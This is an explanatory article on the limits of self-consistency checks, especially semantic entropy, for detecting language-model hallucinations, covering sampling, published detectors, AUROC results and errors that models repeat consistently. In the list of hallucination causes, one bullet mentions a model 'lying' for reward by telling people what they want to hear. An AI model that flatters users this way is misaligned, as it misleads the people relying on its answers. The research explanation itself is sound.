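# Limits of self-consistency checks for detecting language-model hallucinations

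## How a consistency check works

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce fluent but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. A consistency check tries to catch these by asking the model the same question several times and flagging the answer as doubtful when the replies disagree. The method assumes that a model should repeat a fact it learned in training, whereas its answers should vary if it didn't learn the fact. Running the check requires neither the right answer nor a database of facts. But because the check only compares the model's answers with each other, it can miss an error that the model makes every time. Answers that rest on long reasoning are also hard to compare, and each extra answer takes computing time.

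The best-known check, semantic entropy, reached a wide audience through *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* by Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (Nature, 2024). They designed it to detect one kind of hallucination, which they call confabulation. A confabulated answer is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details of how the software runs. In their example, a model is asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib and, given identical instructions, sometimes names the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes an incorrect one, KRAS G12D. The definition excludes errors that a model repeats because it learned them from bad training data.

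### Why one question gets several answers

A model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs it draws one at random, choosing likelier tokens more often. This is called sampling. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia gives Canberra a probability of 0.5, Sydney 0.3 and Melbourne 0.2, treating each name as a single token. Over ten attempts, about five answers should be Canberra, three Sydney and two Melbourne. In longer answers the differences build up, because each token depends on the ones before it, and one unusual draw early in a sentence can change the rest.

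The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the likely tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to one. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities don't change. At 0.5, Canberra rises from 0.5 to about 0.66 and Melbourne falls from 0.2 to about 0.11; at 0.1, Canberra rises above 0.99. At 0, the software takes the most likely token every time. The random seed is the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. A new seed gives new draws for the same question and model.

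Consistency checks deliberately vary a model's answers by sampling at a temperature well above 0. Some unintended variation often remains even at a temperature of 0, which in principle should always give the same answer to the same question. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of this unintended variation to the load on the server. A server handles requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different sum.

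### Choosing an answer and flagging one

Repeated sampling has two uses that are easy to confuse, partly because they often share a name in the literature. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used it to get better answers. They prompted a model to write out its intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, sampled 40 chains for each question, and returned the most common final answer. One problem asks how far Henry rode between his two stops on a 60-mile trip, if he first stopped after 20 miles and stopped again 15 miles before the end. When PaLM-540B chose the most likely token at every step, it subtracted 20 from 60 but not the last 15 miles, and answered 40. Two sampled chains reached the correct answer, 25, by different reasoning. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, the procedure raised the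 model's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%.

Wang and colleagues named this procedure self-consistency, but "majority vote" describes it better. It returns an answer to every question, even when the winning answer has only a dozen of the 40 votes. On GSM8K, they found that the share of chains agreeing with the winning answer closely tracked accuracy, and they suggested treating low agreement as a sign of low confidence, which is a basic form of consistency check. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, and the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) later used the name for detection as well. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) separates the two tasks, using a vote to choose the answer and semantic entropy to decide whether to flag it.

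In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) built a complete detector. They had GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, write 238 Wikipedia-style passages at temperature 0, most of them about individual people. For each passage, they generated 20 more at temperature 1 and measured how well those 20 supported each sentence of the original. They tried five measures of support. The crudest was based on the word in the sentence that appeared least often in the other passages. The best used ChatGPT to judge whether each of the 20 passages supported the sentence, yes or no, and took the share of "no" answers as the score.

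Human annotators had checked all 1,908 sentences for accuracy and found errors in 73% of them. Manakul and colleagues report results as the area under a precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged sentences that really are false, averaged over stricter and looser settings of the detector. Random guessing therefore scores 73. The yes-or-no method scored 93.4, and the best method that used GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 87.5. Picking out the accurate sentences was harder. The yes-or-no method scored 67.1 and token probabilities scored 54.0, compared with 27 for guessing. Agreement across samples thus provided information that the probabilities of a single passage did not, but a detector that scores 67 still labels many false sentences as accurate.

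### Semantic entropy, step by step

SelfCheckGPT scores the sentences of a passage, whereas semantic entropy scores a question by measuring how widely the model's answers to it spread. Entropy is the standard measure of spread in a probability distribution. It is zero when one outcome is certain and grows as the probability divides among more outcomes. Entropy computed directly on text can overstate how much the answers differ, because a model can say one thing in many ways. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), which introduced the method, gives an example. A model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treated as three different answers, these have an entropy of 0.94, the same as "Paris", "Rome" and "London" would have with those probabilities. Counting the two Paris answers as one lowers the entropy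 to 0.33.

To start the procedure, Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers per question at temperature 1, changing only the seed. They also drew one answer at temperature 0.1 to estimate the model's best attempt, and graded it as right or wrong. Kuhn and colleagues had earlier found that raising the temperature made answers more varied but less accurate, and that detection worked best at 0.5 in their experiments. Farquhar and colleagues reported in 2024 that their method is not particularly sensitive to such details.

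Next the program sorts the answers by meaning, using entailment. One sentence entails another when its truth guarantees the other's truth. Two answers count as equivalent when each entails the other, given the question. (The question is needed because "Paris" on its own asserts nothing.) The program compares each answer in turn with one member of every existing group. If each entails the other, the answer joins that group; if no group fits, it starts a new one. A second language model judges entailment. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a small model trained for this task. On 300 generations that they labelled by hand, it was right 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on the other. For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5.

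The program can separate answers that agree or group answers that differ. When Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B, a model from Meta, when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some samples gave 1 October 1998 and another just 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program separated them and raised a false alarm. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post by the Oxford group that developed the method, reports the opposite mistake. A model asked what encephalitis inflames gave answers including "brain" and "central nervous system", and the program treated them as the same. The group advises looking at real examples from the intended application before using the method. Answers that make several claims are even harder to sort, and for biographies the researchers first broke the text into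 single claims.

Each group then needs a probability. The model's probability for an answer is the product of its token probabilities, which shrinks with every extra token, so the researchers average over the length of the answer to keep long answers from looking improbable merely because they are long. They add up the results within each group and divide by the total over all groups. The semantic entropy is

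$$SE = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\log p(c)$$

where c runs over the groups and p(c) is the probability of group c. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Many commercial services return text without probabilities, so Farquhar and colleagues also offer a discrete version, which takes p(c) to be the fraction of sampled answers that fall in group c. In their tests it performed about as well as the full version. For the Australian question, five answers of Canberra, three of Sydney and two of Melbourne give probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The terms of the sum are 0.347, 0.361 and 0.322, which add up to about 1.03 nats. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, 2.30 nats.

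| Ten answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" | Discrete semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 5 Canberra, 3 Sydney, 2 Melbourne | 1.03 |
| 9 Canberra, 1 Sydney | 0.33 |
| 10 Canberra | 0 |
| 10 Sydney | 0 |

Canberra is the capital of Australia, but a consistency check would give ten equivalent answers a score of 0 whether they all named Canberra or all named the same wrong city.

Scores from different studies are not always on the same scale. *Detecting LLM confabulations with semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post that reimplements the discrete version, follows a worked example from the Nature paper's supplement but uses base-10 logarithms, so a score of 1.03 becomes 0.45. This does not change how questions rank by doubtfulness. The number of samples matters more. With only ten answers, some meanings the model could produce will be missing, and the discrete score tends to be too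 low. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on five models, including Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. They used the full version with 100 samples as a stand-in for the true value, and the usual ten-sample score was lower on average.

One correction for small samples draws on ecology, where researchers use the number of species recorded only once in a survey to estimate how many were missed. If ten answers fall into five groups and three of those groups hold a single answer, the classic formula gives an estimate of about seven possible meanings. Correcting the entropy this way brought it closer to the value computed from 100 samples for every model and dataset in the comparison. No correction removes the problem entirely because, as *SENECA* (2026), a paper on estimating entropy from small samples, points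 out, discrete entropy has no unbiased estimator in general.

### How well the score picks out wrong answers

Researchers usually evaluate such a detector by its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the detector gives a more doubtful score to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. AUROC measures only how well the detector ranks answers, so whoever deploys it must still choose the score at which to flag an answer.

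Farquhar and colleagues tested six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters from three families of the time (LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral). They used 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, the life sciences, real Google searches and elementary maths problems. GPT-4 graded the answers against reference answers, and the researchers checked its grading against human judgement. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of dataset and model, which means that it scored a wrong answer higher than a right one in about 79 of every 100 pairs.

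The researchers compared semantic entropy with three alternatives. Naive entropy, which treats every wording as a separate answer, scored 0.691, so grouping answers by meaning added about 0.1. For P(True), the researchers showed the model its own sampled answers, asked whether the main one was true, and measured the probability it assigned to "true". With up to 20 solved examples in the prompt, this method scored 0.698. The third alternative was a probe, a small classifier that the researchers trained on the model's internal activations to predict whether its answer would be right. It scored 0.687, and did worse when the training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training examples. P(True) improved as the models grew, and the researchers thought it might become more competitive on very capable ones.

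The test counted every wrong answer, including those that were not confabulations. A method aimed only at confabulations still beat methods that can also catch other kinds of error, so Farquhar and colleagues argue that confabulations must make up a large part of the errors. The argument is reasonable for their set-up. But they withheld the reference passages that come with some of the datasets to make the questions harder and induce confabulations, because the models got too much right when given the passages. A model that has to answer from memory has more opportunity to invent, so the share of confabulations in this experiment may not be the same for a chatbot that can look things up.

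The 0.790 figure comes from models that newer ones have long since replaced, but semantic entropy is still used as a baseline. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), a study of how hallucinations grow with model size, runs it with 25 samples per prompt and uses the same small DeBERTa model to judge entailment.

The most direct use of the score is to let a system decline the questions on which its answers vary most. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. If it declines the 20 with the highest entropy, and 16 of those would have been wrong, 56 of the remaining 80 answers are right, an accuracy of 70%. If it declines another 20, of which 12 would have been wrong, accuracy on the remaining 60 rises to 80%, but the system has also declined 12 questions that it would have answered correctly. Declining questions at random would, on average, have left accuracy at 60%. Farquhar and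 colleagues call the accuracy on the remaining questions rejection accuracy, and they summarize it across all cut-offs as the area under the rejection accuracy curve. Semantic entropy also scored higher than the alternatives on this measure. Because the area depends on the model's original accuracy, it is of little use for comparing detectors across different models.

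## Why agreement does not establish truth

Declining the questions with the highest semantic entropy raises accuracy only if varied answers tend to be wrong and repeated answers tend to be right. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SAC3*, make the underlying assumption explicit. With the measuring step added, the argument runs as follows:

- A model that knows the answer repeats it.
- A model that does not know the answer gives answers that vary.
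- A program can measure how much the answers vary in meaning.
- Therefore disagreement signals an error, and agreement signals a true answer.

Here, a model "knows" an answer if it can give the right answer to a straightforward question, whether or not it does so every time. Agreement is a sign of truth only if the model's answers vary when it doesn't know the right one. To treat disagreement as a sign of error, we must assume that the model repeats answers it knows. Even then, inferring error goes slightly too far, because a guess can be right. In the sotorasib example, some of the varying answers named the correct protein. Zhang and colleagues conclude that consistency is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth.

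Good evidence supports the argument as a description of what usually happens. Kuhn and colleagues tested a 30-billion-parameter model, using ten answers to each question. On average, the answers had significantly more distinct meanings when the model got a question wrong than when it got one right. Simply counting the meanings detected wrong answers reasonably well. But each premise of the argument has exceptions, and some of them are common.

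### A false answer that stays the same

Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether pi is smaller than 3.2, and it consistently gave the wrong answer. They also asked a model whether 3691 is a prime number. It is, but the model answered no every time. Two of the three answers they print wrongly list 7 and 13 as factors, and the third wrongly lists 7 and 19. A check that compares only the verdicts would find perfect agreement despite the different factors. When the researchers reworded the question, the same model answered that 3691 is prime. Resampling could not reveal this because it repeats the same wording.

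Questions that people often get wrong are especially hard for consistency checks. TruthfulQA is a benchmark of such questions, many of them about popular myths. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a test of semantic entropy on it with five answers per question. Wrong answers had a higher average entropy than right ones (0.115 compared with 0.060), but the scores overlapped so much that the AUROC was only 0.58. Farquhar and colleagues had averaged 0.790 on their five datasets. *The Confidence Manifold* attributes its result to models learning the misconceptions in training and then stating them confidently.

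Training can also make a model's answers less varied in general. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) compared versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B with and without this further training. The sampled answers all had the same meaning on 1.0% of questions for the base model and 28.5% for the further-trained one. A consistency check cannot rank such questions. In a test on 790 TruthfulQA questions, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 only reduced the share of questions with a single meaning from 40% to 38%.

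These figures come from an unreviewed preprint by one independent researcher, and they depend heavily on how the program groups answers. Comparing pairs of adjacent words gave the 40% figure, while comparing numerical representations of the sentences gave 79%. The effect also differs between models. The further-trained version of Mistral-7B gave answers that all had the same meaning for only 1.0% of questions. A repeated answer is also not necessarily an error, since a model that has become more reliable will repeat itself too.

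### What semantic entropy was designed to catch

Farquhar and colleagues drew a boundary around their method from the start. They distinguish confabulation from three other causes of false answers, all of which can look similar to a user:

- **Erroneous training data.** The model learned something false, such as a common misconception. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, give an example from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which consistently named Rosa Parks as the first person to refuse to give up her bus seat during the US civil rights movement. Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier.
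- **"Lying" in pursuit of a reward.** Training that rewards answers people approve of could, for instance, teach a model to tell them what they want to hear.
- **Systematic failures of reasoning or generalization.** If PaLM-540B had left out the last 15 miles of Henry's trip in every chain of thought, every chain would have ended in the same wrong answer.

In each case, the cause can affect every sample, so changing the random seed may not change the answer. Farquhar and colleagues argue that calling all of these cases "hallucination" is unhelpful because they need different remedies. They also say that semantic entropy does not guarantee factual answers.

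Farquhar repeated the warning in *Major research into 'hallucinating' generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, the University of Oxford's press release for the Nature paper. He said that the method won't catch consistent mistakes, and that the most dangerous failures come when a system "does something bad but is confident and systematic".

The researchers defend semantic entropy by arguing that its success suggests confabulations were "a principal category of errors". They also regard their results as a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations, since the test penalised it for missing errors it was not meant to find.

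The lower bound is plausible. The inference about how common confabulations are is less secure, because semantic entropy beat a weak probe, which could have lost even if many errors were consistent. On TruthfulQA, probes in *The Confidence Manifold* scored between 0.77 and 0.92, while semantic entropy scored 0.58. Which kind of error is most common depends on the questions as well as the model, so the 2024 result can't establish which kind is most common in other uses.

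### Questions with more than one right answer

A model's answers can vary without being wrong. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) uses the example "What is a date?", which could refer to a fruit, a calendar day or a romantic meeting. It describes two hypothetical models, one that gives a different acceptable answer each time and another whose answers are just as varied but include nonsense. Both get the same semantic entropy score. A third hypothetical model mostly repeats one nonsensical answer, and its score indicates that it is fairly certain. The score does separate a good model from a bad one on "What is the capital of France?", which has only one right answer.

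Ilia and Aziz propose asking a second language model whether each sampled answer is acceptable, and using the share judged acceptable as the measure of confidence. In tests on OPT, a family of older models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, this measure predicted correct answers better than semantic entropy did, on both clear and ambiguous questions. The method does not rely on agreement alone, but the second model has to judge each answer without seeing the reference answers, so its mistakes can affect the confidence measure.

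Many of the questions researchers use to test detectors are ambiguous. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, give two examples from AmbigQA, a dataset based on real Google searches. The first is what it is called "when you mix up the letters of a word", for which the dataset accepts both "anagram" and "dyslexia". The second is the most common type of rock in the Earth's crust, which is mafic rock under the oceans but granite on the continents. More than half of the searches behind AmbigQA are ambiguous, according to its creators. About 16% of the questions in TriviaQA, one of the five datasets in the Nature paper, are also ambiguous, although the dataset isn't meant to be.

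Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that errors became more frequent as semantic entropy rose, but mainly on clear questions. On ambiguous questions, the error rate was similar at low and high entropy. They cite a proof by Tomov and colleagues that scores based on consistency are guaranteed to correlate with a lack of knowledge only when the question itself leaves no uncertainty about the answer.

Semantic entropy barely distinguished ambiguous questions from unambiguous ones for Llama 3.1 8B on AmbigQA, with an AUROC of 0.54. Classifiers trained on the model's internal activations reached 0.71 to 0.73. High entropy alone therefore gives a system little basis for deciding whether to look something up or ask the user what they meant.

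Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, measured how much these situations affect detectors. They built 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one version had a single right answer, another accepted any of several (such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and the third left out information, so the right response was to ask for clarification. GPT-5 drafted the rewrites and human annotators checked them. The researchers tested 16 detection methods on five models, including GPT-4.1.

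Each method's score measures how much the quality of the remaining answers improves when the most doubtful ones are declined. A score of 0 means no better than declining at random, and 1 means as good as a perfect ranking. Semantic entropy scored 0.589 on questions with a single right answer, 0.429 on those with several, and 0.444 on a mix of single-answer and incomplete questions. Incomplete questions can cause missed problems as well as false alarms. If the model interprets such a question the same way every time, its answers agree, although it should have asked what the user meant.

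All 16 methods did worse when a lack of knowledge was no longer the only source of uncertainty. Semantic entropy had the highest score on questions with several right answers. Asking the model to state its confidence had done slightly better than semantic entropy on single-answer questions, at 0.611, but fell to 0.262 on questions with several right answers. Ambiguity is a serious problem for consistency checks, but Goloburda and colleagues' results give no reason to think that switching to another common score would solve it.

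A model can also contain the answer to a clear question and fail to give it consistently. Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether a US state had ever had a senator who attended a particular college. At temperature 0 it answered correctly, but at a higher temperature it gave several incorrect answers, so a consistency check would have flagged the correct answer. *HACK* (2025), a study that separates the knowledge models contain from their certainty, found many correct answers with low certainty even when the model contained the relevant knowledge. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that models sometimes give a wrong answer with high certainty and low semantic entropy even when they contain the right one.

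### Mistakes in grouping answers

The program that compares a model's answers can report a disagreement even when they all agree, as it did with "1998" and "1 October 1998" in the BSkyB example. Both fit the reference answer, 1998. Farquhar and colleagues print three of the sampled answers, two with the full date and one with only the year. On these three alone, the discrete score would be 0.64 nats instead of 0. Naive entropy, which is less accurate overall, correctly did not flag this case.

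Farquhar and colleagues point out that the distinction would matter in some contexts. For example, the year alone does not answer someone who asks for the day of a launch. How answers should be grouped therefore depends on what the person wants to know, and entailment between two sentences cannot fully capture that.

A looser rule would fix this example. For their experiment on biographies, the researchers counted two answers as equivalent if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. Under that rule, "1998" and "1 October 1998" are equivalent. But the grouping program compares each new answer with only one member of a group. If that member is "1998", then "1 October 1998" and "5 March 1998" could both join the group, and the program would miss the contradiction between them.

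Refusals cause a different problem. In the biography experiment, GPT-4 often replied that the information was not available. Ten such replies all mean the same thing, so their entropy is zero, which would count as certainty even though none of them answers the question. Farquhar and colleagues had to add a rule by hand that set the uncertainty to its maximum if more than half of the answers contained phrases such as "unknown" or "not available".

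### Do detection scores track correctness?

Ganesh and colleagues tested whether common detection scores separate right answers from wrong ones, or consistent answers from inconsistent ones. They changed the prompt, rather than the random seed, in ways that shouldn't affect the answer. On TruthfulQA, they shuffled the six example questions before the real one into 50 orders. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, they put the answer options in 20 orders. On the Wikipedia-based Wiki-FACTOR, they used ten automatic paraphrases. They call the resulting changes in individual answers prompt multiplicity.

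A model's overall accuracy can hide changes in its individual answers. Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct each answered about 35% of the Med-HALT questions correctly, and reordering the options barely affected either figure. Yet at least one reordering changed the answer on 61% of questions for the Llama 2 model and on 31% for the Llama 3 model. On a question about a pregnant woman with possible Lyme disease, the base version of Llama 3 8B changed its choice of drug with the order of the options. The Instruct version consistently chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. A doctor who asked twice might notice the base version's inconsistency but miss the Instruct version's error.

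The researchers counted an answer as consistent if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt had at least an 80% chance of producing the same choice. For each of four detection scores, they calculated each of 16 models' average score on right answers and on wrong answers. They then used a Wilcoxon test, which compares paired measurements, to see whether the two sets of averages differed by more than chance would explain. They repeated the test for consistent and inconsistent answers. The table counts the scores with a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

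| Benchmark | Scores that differed between right and wrong answers | Scores that differed between consistent and inconsistent answers |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Wiki-FACTOR | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Med-HALT | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Ganesh and colleagues conclude that the scores detect consistency and not correctness. This conclusion is too strong for Wiki-FACTOR and Med-HALT, where most of the scores differed by both consistency and correctness. The TruthfulQA results support it much better, and the errors on that benchmark are mostly consistent.

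The test has other limits. A p-value shows whether a difference is likely to be real, but is a poor guide to its size. The researchers also acknowledge that averaging may hide some of a score's predictive power. The 16 models include several versions from the same families, so they are not fully independent, and the newest is Llama 3 8B. In an appendix, the researchers repeat the tests with other thresholds for consistency, and the p-values for correctness change too. For one score on Med-HALT, the p-value rises from below 0.001 to 0.072. This is puzzling, because the threshold should not affect which answers count as correct.

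None of the four scores in the study by Ganesh and colleagues comes from resampling answers. "SelfCheck" comes from asking the model once whether its chosen answer is correct, and "Entropy" measures how the model's probability spreads over the multiple-choice options. The study therefore doesn't directly test SelfCheckGPT or semantic entropy. Those methods are designed to measure agreement, so their usefulness depends on how closely agreement follows correctness in free-form answers, a question Ganesh and colleagues left for future work.

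### Why a better model can be harder to check

The value of agreement depends on the errors a model makes. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each sampled ten times, and gets 80 right. It gives the same answer all ten times for 72 of the questions it gets right and 8 of the 20 it gets wrong. A consistency check that flags any disagreement accepts these 80 answers, of which 72, or 90%, are right. It flags the other 12 errors, or 60% of all errors, along with 8 right answers.

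Suppose a better model gets 90 of 100 answers right, 81 of them unanimously, but still repeats 8 of its 10 errors in every sample. The check accepts 89 answers, 91% of which are right, but catches only 2 of the 10 errors.

| | First model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 90 |
| Right and unanimous | 72 | 81 |
| Wrong and unanimous | 8 | 8 |
| Share of unanimous answers that are right | 90% | 91% |
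| Share of errors caught | 60% | 20% |
| Flagged answers that are wrong | 12 of 20 | 2 of 11 |
| AUROC of the check | 0.75 | 0.55 |

For the first model, knowing that an answer is unanimous raises the chance that it is right from 80% to 90%. For the better model, it raises the chance from 90% to only 91%. The general formula is

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{unanimous})=\frac{a\,r}{a\,r+(1-a)\,w}$$

where a is the model's accuracy, r is the share of its right answers that are unanimous, and w is the share of its wrong answers that are unanimous. In both cases r is 0.9, but w doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. If w reached 0.9 as well, the formula would reduce to a, and agreement would provide no information beyond the model's overall accuracy.

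The better model is still the safer choice because it makes half as many errors. But a user who trusts its unanimous answers accepts just as many false ones as before, and the flags are much less useful because most of them now fall on correct answers. The example assumes that improvement removes only inconsistent errors. Real training might also correct some of the false answers that a model repeats, in which case w would rise less, or even fall.

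## How common consistent errors are and how often detectors miss them

In the worked example, the check became less useful because the better model repeated most of its remaining errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern in real models. They counted consistent and inconsistent errors in models of different sizes, then measured how well several detectors found each kind.

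### Counting the errors a model repeats

Tan and colleagues start with the answer a model gives at temperature 0, which they treat as its best attempt. If that answer is wrong, they draw 15 more at temperature 0.5 and compare their meanings, using the same two-way entailment test as semantic entropy. The error is consistent if

$$r_1 \equiv r_2 \equiv \cdots \equiv r_{15} \equiv r^{g}$$

where $r^{g}$ is the answer at temperature 0, $r_1$ to $r_{15}$ are the samples, and ≡ means that two answers have the same meaning. Every other error is inconsistent.

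The rule lowers the count of consistent errors, because an error counts as inconsistent even if a model gives the same wrong answer 14 times and something else once. The temperature probably raises the count. Samples vary less at 0.5 than at 1, the setting Farquhar and colleagues used, so some of the errors that Tan and colleagues call consistent would probably vary at 1. Llama 3.1 70B graded the answers, and the researchers removed any it classed as refusals. They checked 300 of its grades by hand and disagreed with one.

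They applied the definition to nine models trained to follow instructions: five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models with 1 to 70 billion. The questions came from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more, so consistent errors made up a larger share of their errors.

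The worked example assumed this direction, but a steady total doesn't mean that a larger model repeats the same errors as a smaller one. It may correct some of them and consistently give the same wrong answer to other questions where the smaller model's answers varied. The counts can't distinguish these possibilities. They also come from short factual questions and models released in 2024, so they don't establish that consistent errors will persist at every scale or in every use.

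### How well detectors find each kind

For the detection tests, Tan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. For each model and dataset, they built one set of answers in which all the errors were consistent and another in which all were inconsistent. Both sets had the same number of wrong answers and the same number of right ones. The table gives the average AUROC over the eight combinations of model and dataset, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

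| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.88 (0.82–0.92) | 0.46 (0.36–0.54) |
| Token probability | 0.75 (0.65–0.86) | 0.56 (0.46–0.63) |
| P(True) | 0.79 (0.67–0.85) | 0.66 (0.53–0.75) |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.89 (0.86–0.92) | 0.75 (0.69–0.79) |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.91 (0.86–0.96) | 0.81 (0.75–0.86) |

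Semantic entropy was the best of the three training-free methods when the errors were inconsistent and the worst when they were consistent. Its average AUROC on consistent errors was 0.46, slightly below chance. If every consistent error has an entropy of zero, and so does a share r of the right answers, the detector never scores an error as more doubtful than a right answer. The two tie with probability r, and each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is r/2. If 92% of right answers are unanimous, the AUROC is 0.46. The other 8% vary a little, so they look more doubtful than the errors.

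The AUROC exceeded 0.5 in two of the eight combinations. By the same reasoning, this could not happen if every consistent error had zero entropy, so some must have had entropy above zero. This is probably because the ten answers used for scoring sometimes included one that disagreed with the rest, even though the 15 used for the definition all agreed.

Token probability averages the log-probabilities of the tokens in a single answer, without resampling, and treats a low average as a sign of error. But a model usually repeats an answer because it assigns that answer a high probability, so this method tends to miss consistent errors too. P(True) fell less, from 0.79 to 0.66. The version in this test was simpler than the Nature paper's because the model saw only its own answer, without other samples or solved examples.

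The probes did best on both kinds of error, though their AUROC was also 0.10 to 0.14 lower on the consistent ones. Tan and colleagues conclude that one model's internal activations may not provide enough information to detect consistent errors, and they propose adding a probe on a second model. Their results also give some reason for optimism, since the better probe, with an AUROC of 0.81, detected consistent errors about as well as semantic entropy detected errors of all kinds in 2024. However, the test favoured the probes because they were trained on labelled examples of the same kind of error they were tested on. A probe trained on an ordinary mixture of errors might do worse on the consistent ones.

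*Semantic Energy* (2025) reports a similar result for a newer model, Qwen3-8B. One of its tests includes only questions on which all the sampled answers had the same meaning. These unanimous answers were right 75% of the time on TriviaQA and 56% of the time on a second dataset, CSQA. Semantic entropy cannot rank these questions, so its AUROC is 0.5. An alternative score, based on the raw values that the model turns into token probabilities, reached 0.62 on TriviaQA and 0.67 on CSQA.

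### How one average combines the two

Studies of detectors usually report one AUROC for all errors. In each comparison, the wrong answer is a consistent error with a probability equal to the share of errors that are consistent. If the right answers stay the same, the overall figure is therefore a weighted mean:

$$A_{\text{all}} = s\,A_{\text{con}} + (1-s)\,A_{\text{inc}}$$

Here s is the share of errors that are consistent, and the other two terms are the detector's AUROC on consistent and inconsistent errors. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, Tan and colleagues found that semantic entropy scored 0.461 on consistent errors and 0.882 on inconsistent ones. With these two scores held fixed, the overall AUROC would be about 0.76 if 30% of the errors were consistent and about 0.63 if 60% were.

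The overall figure of 0.76 in this example combines good performance on 70% of the errors with no ability to detect the other 30%, though it looks like moderate skill at finding errors in general. A change in the proportions of these two groups also explains why the better model had the lower AUROC in the worked example.

The formula may also help explain why the older results differ. With the same two scores, an overall AUROC of 0.790, the average in the Nature paper, would mean that about 22% of errors were consistent, while the 0.58 that *The Confidence Manifold* reports on TruthfulQA would mean about 72%. These percentages are illustrations, not estimates, because the studies used different models, temperatures and questions. But a larger share of repeated misconceptions on TruthfulQA could account for the gap between the two AUROCs.

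### Is the result true by definition?

A detector that looks for disagreement between a model's answers must fail on errors chosen because the answers agree, so we may learn nothing new about models from its low score on such a test.

The objection is largely correct for semantic entropy, as the r/2 calculation shows. But it doesn't apply to the number of consistent errors, which no definition can determine, and it doesn't explain why P(True) and the probes did worse, since neither compares samples. Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) tested the objection directly in *The Detectability Gap* by changing the detector while keeping the two groups of errors fixed.

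The experiments used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 generate one token at a time. LLaDA and Dream are diffusion language models, which start with a fully masked answer and fill in the words over many steps. Each model answered questions from TriviaQA, PopQA and HotpotQA three times each, making 12 combinations of model and dataset. A question counted as an error if none of the three answers contained the correct one. It counted as a high-agreement error if at least two of the three wrong answers matched, and as a low-agreement error otherwise. In one high-agreement error, LLaDA was asked which sport the footballer Masahito Noto plays and answered baseball all three times.

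A detector based on disagreement between the three answers had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96 on low-agreement errors and 0.34 to 0.55 on high-agreement ones. The gap ranged from 0.35 to 0.46. Darshan and colleagues do not treat the gap as independent evidence, because the detector's score is almost perfectly correlated with the measure that defines the groups.

They then replaced the detector with two others that do not reuse the grouping calculation. One measures how many words the full responses share. The other converts each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measures the distance between the lists. The gap shrank but stayed positive in all 12 combinations, and every 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

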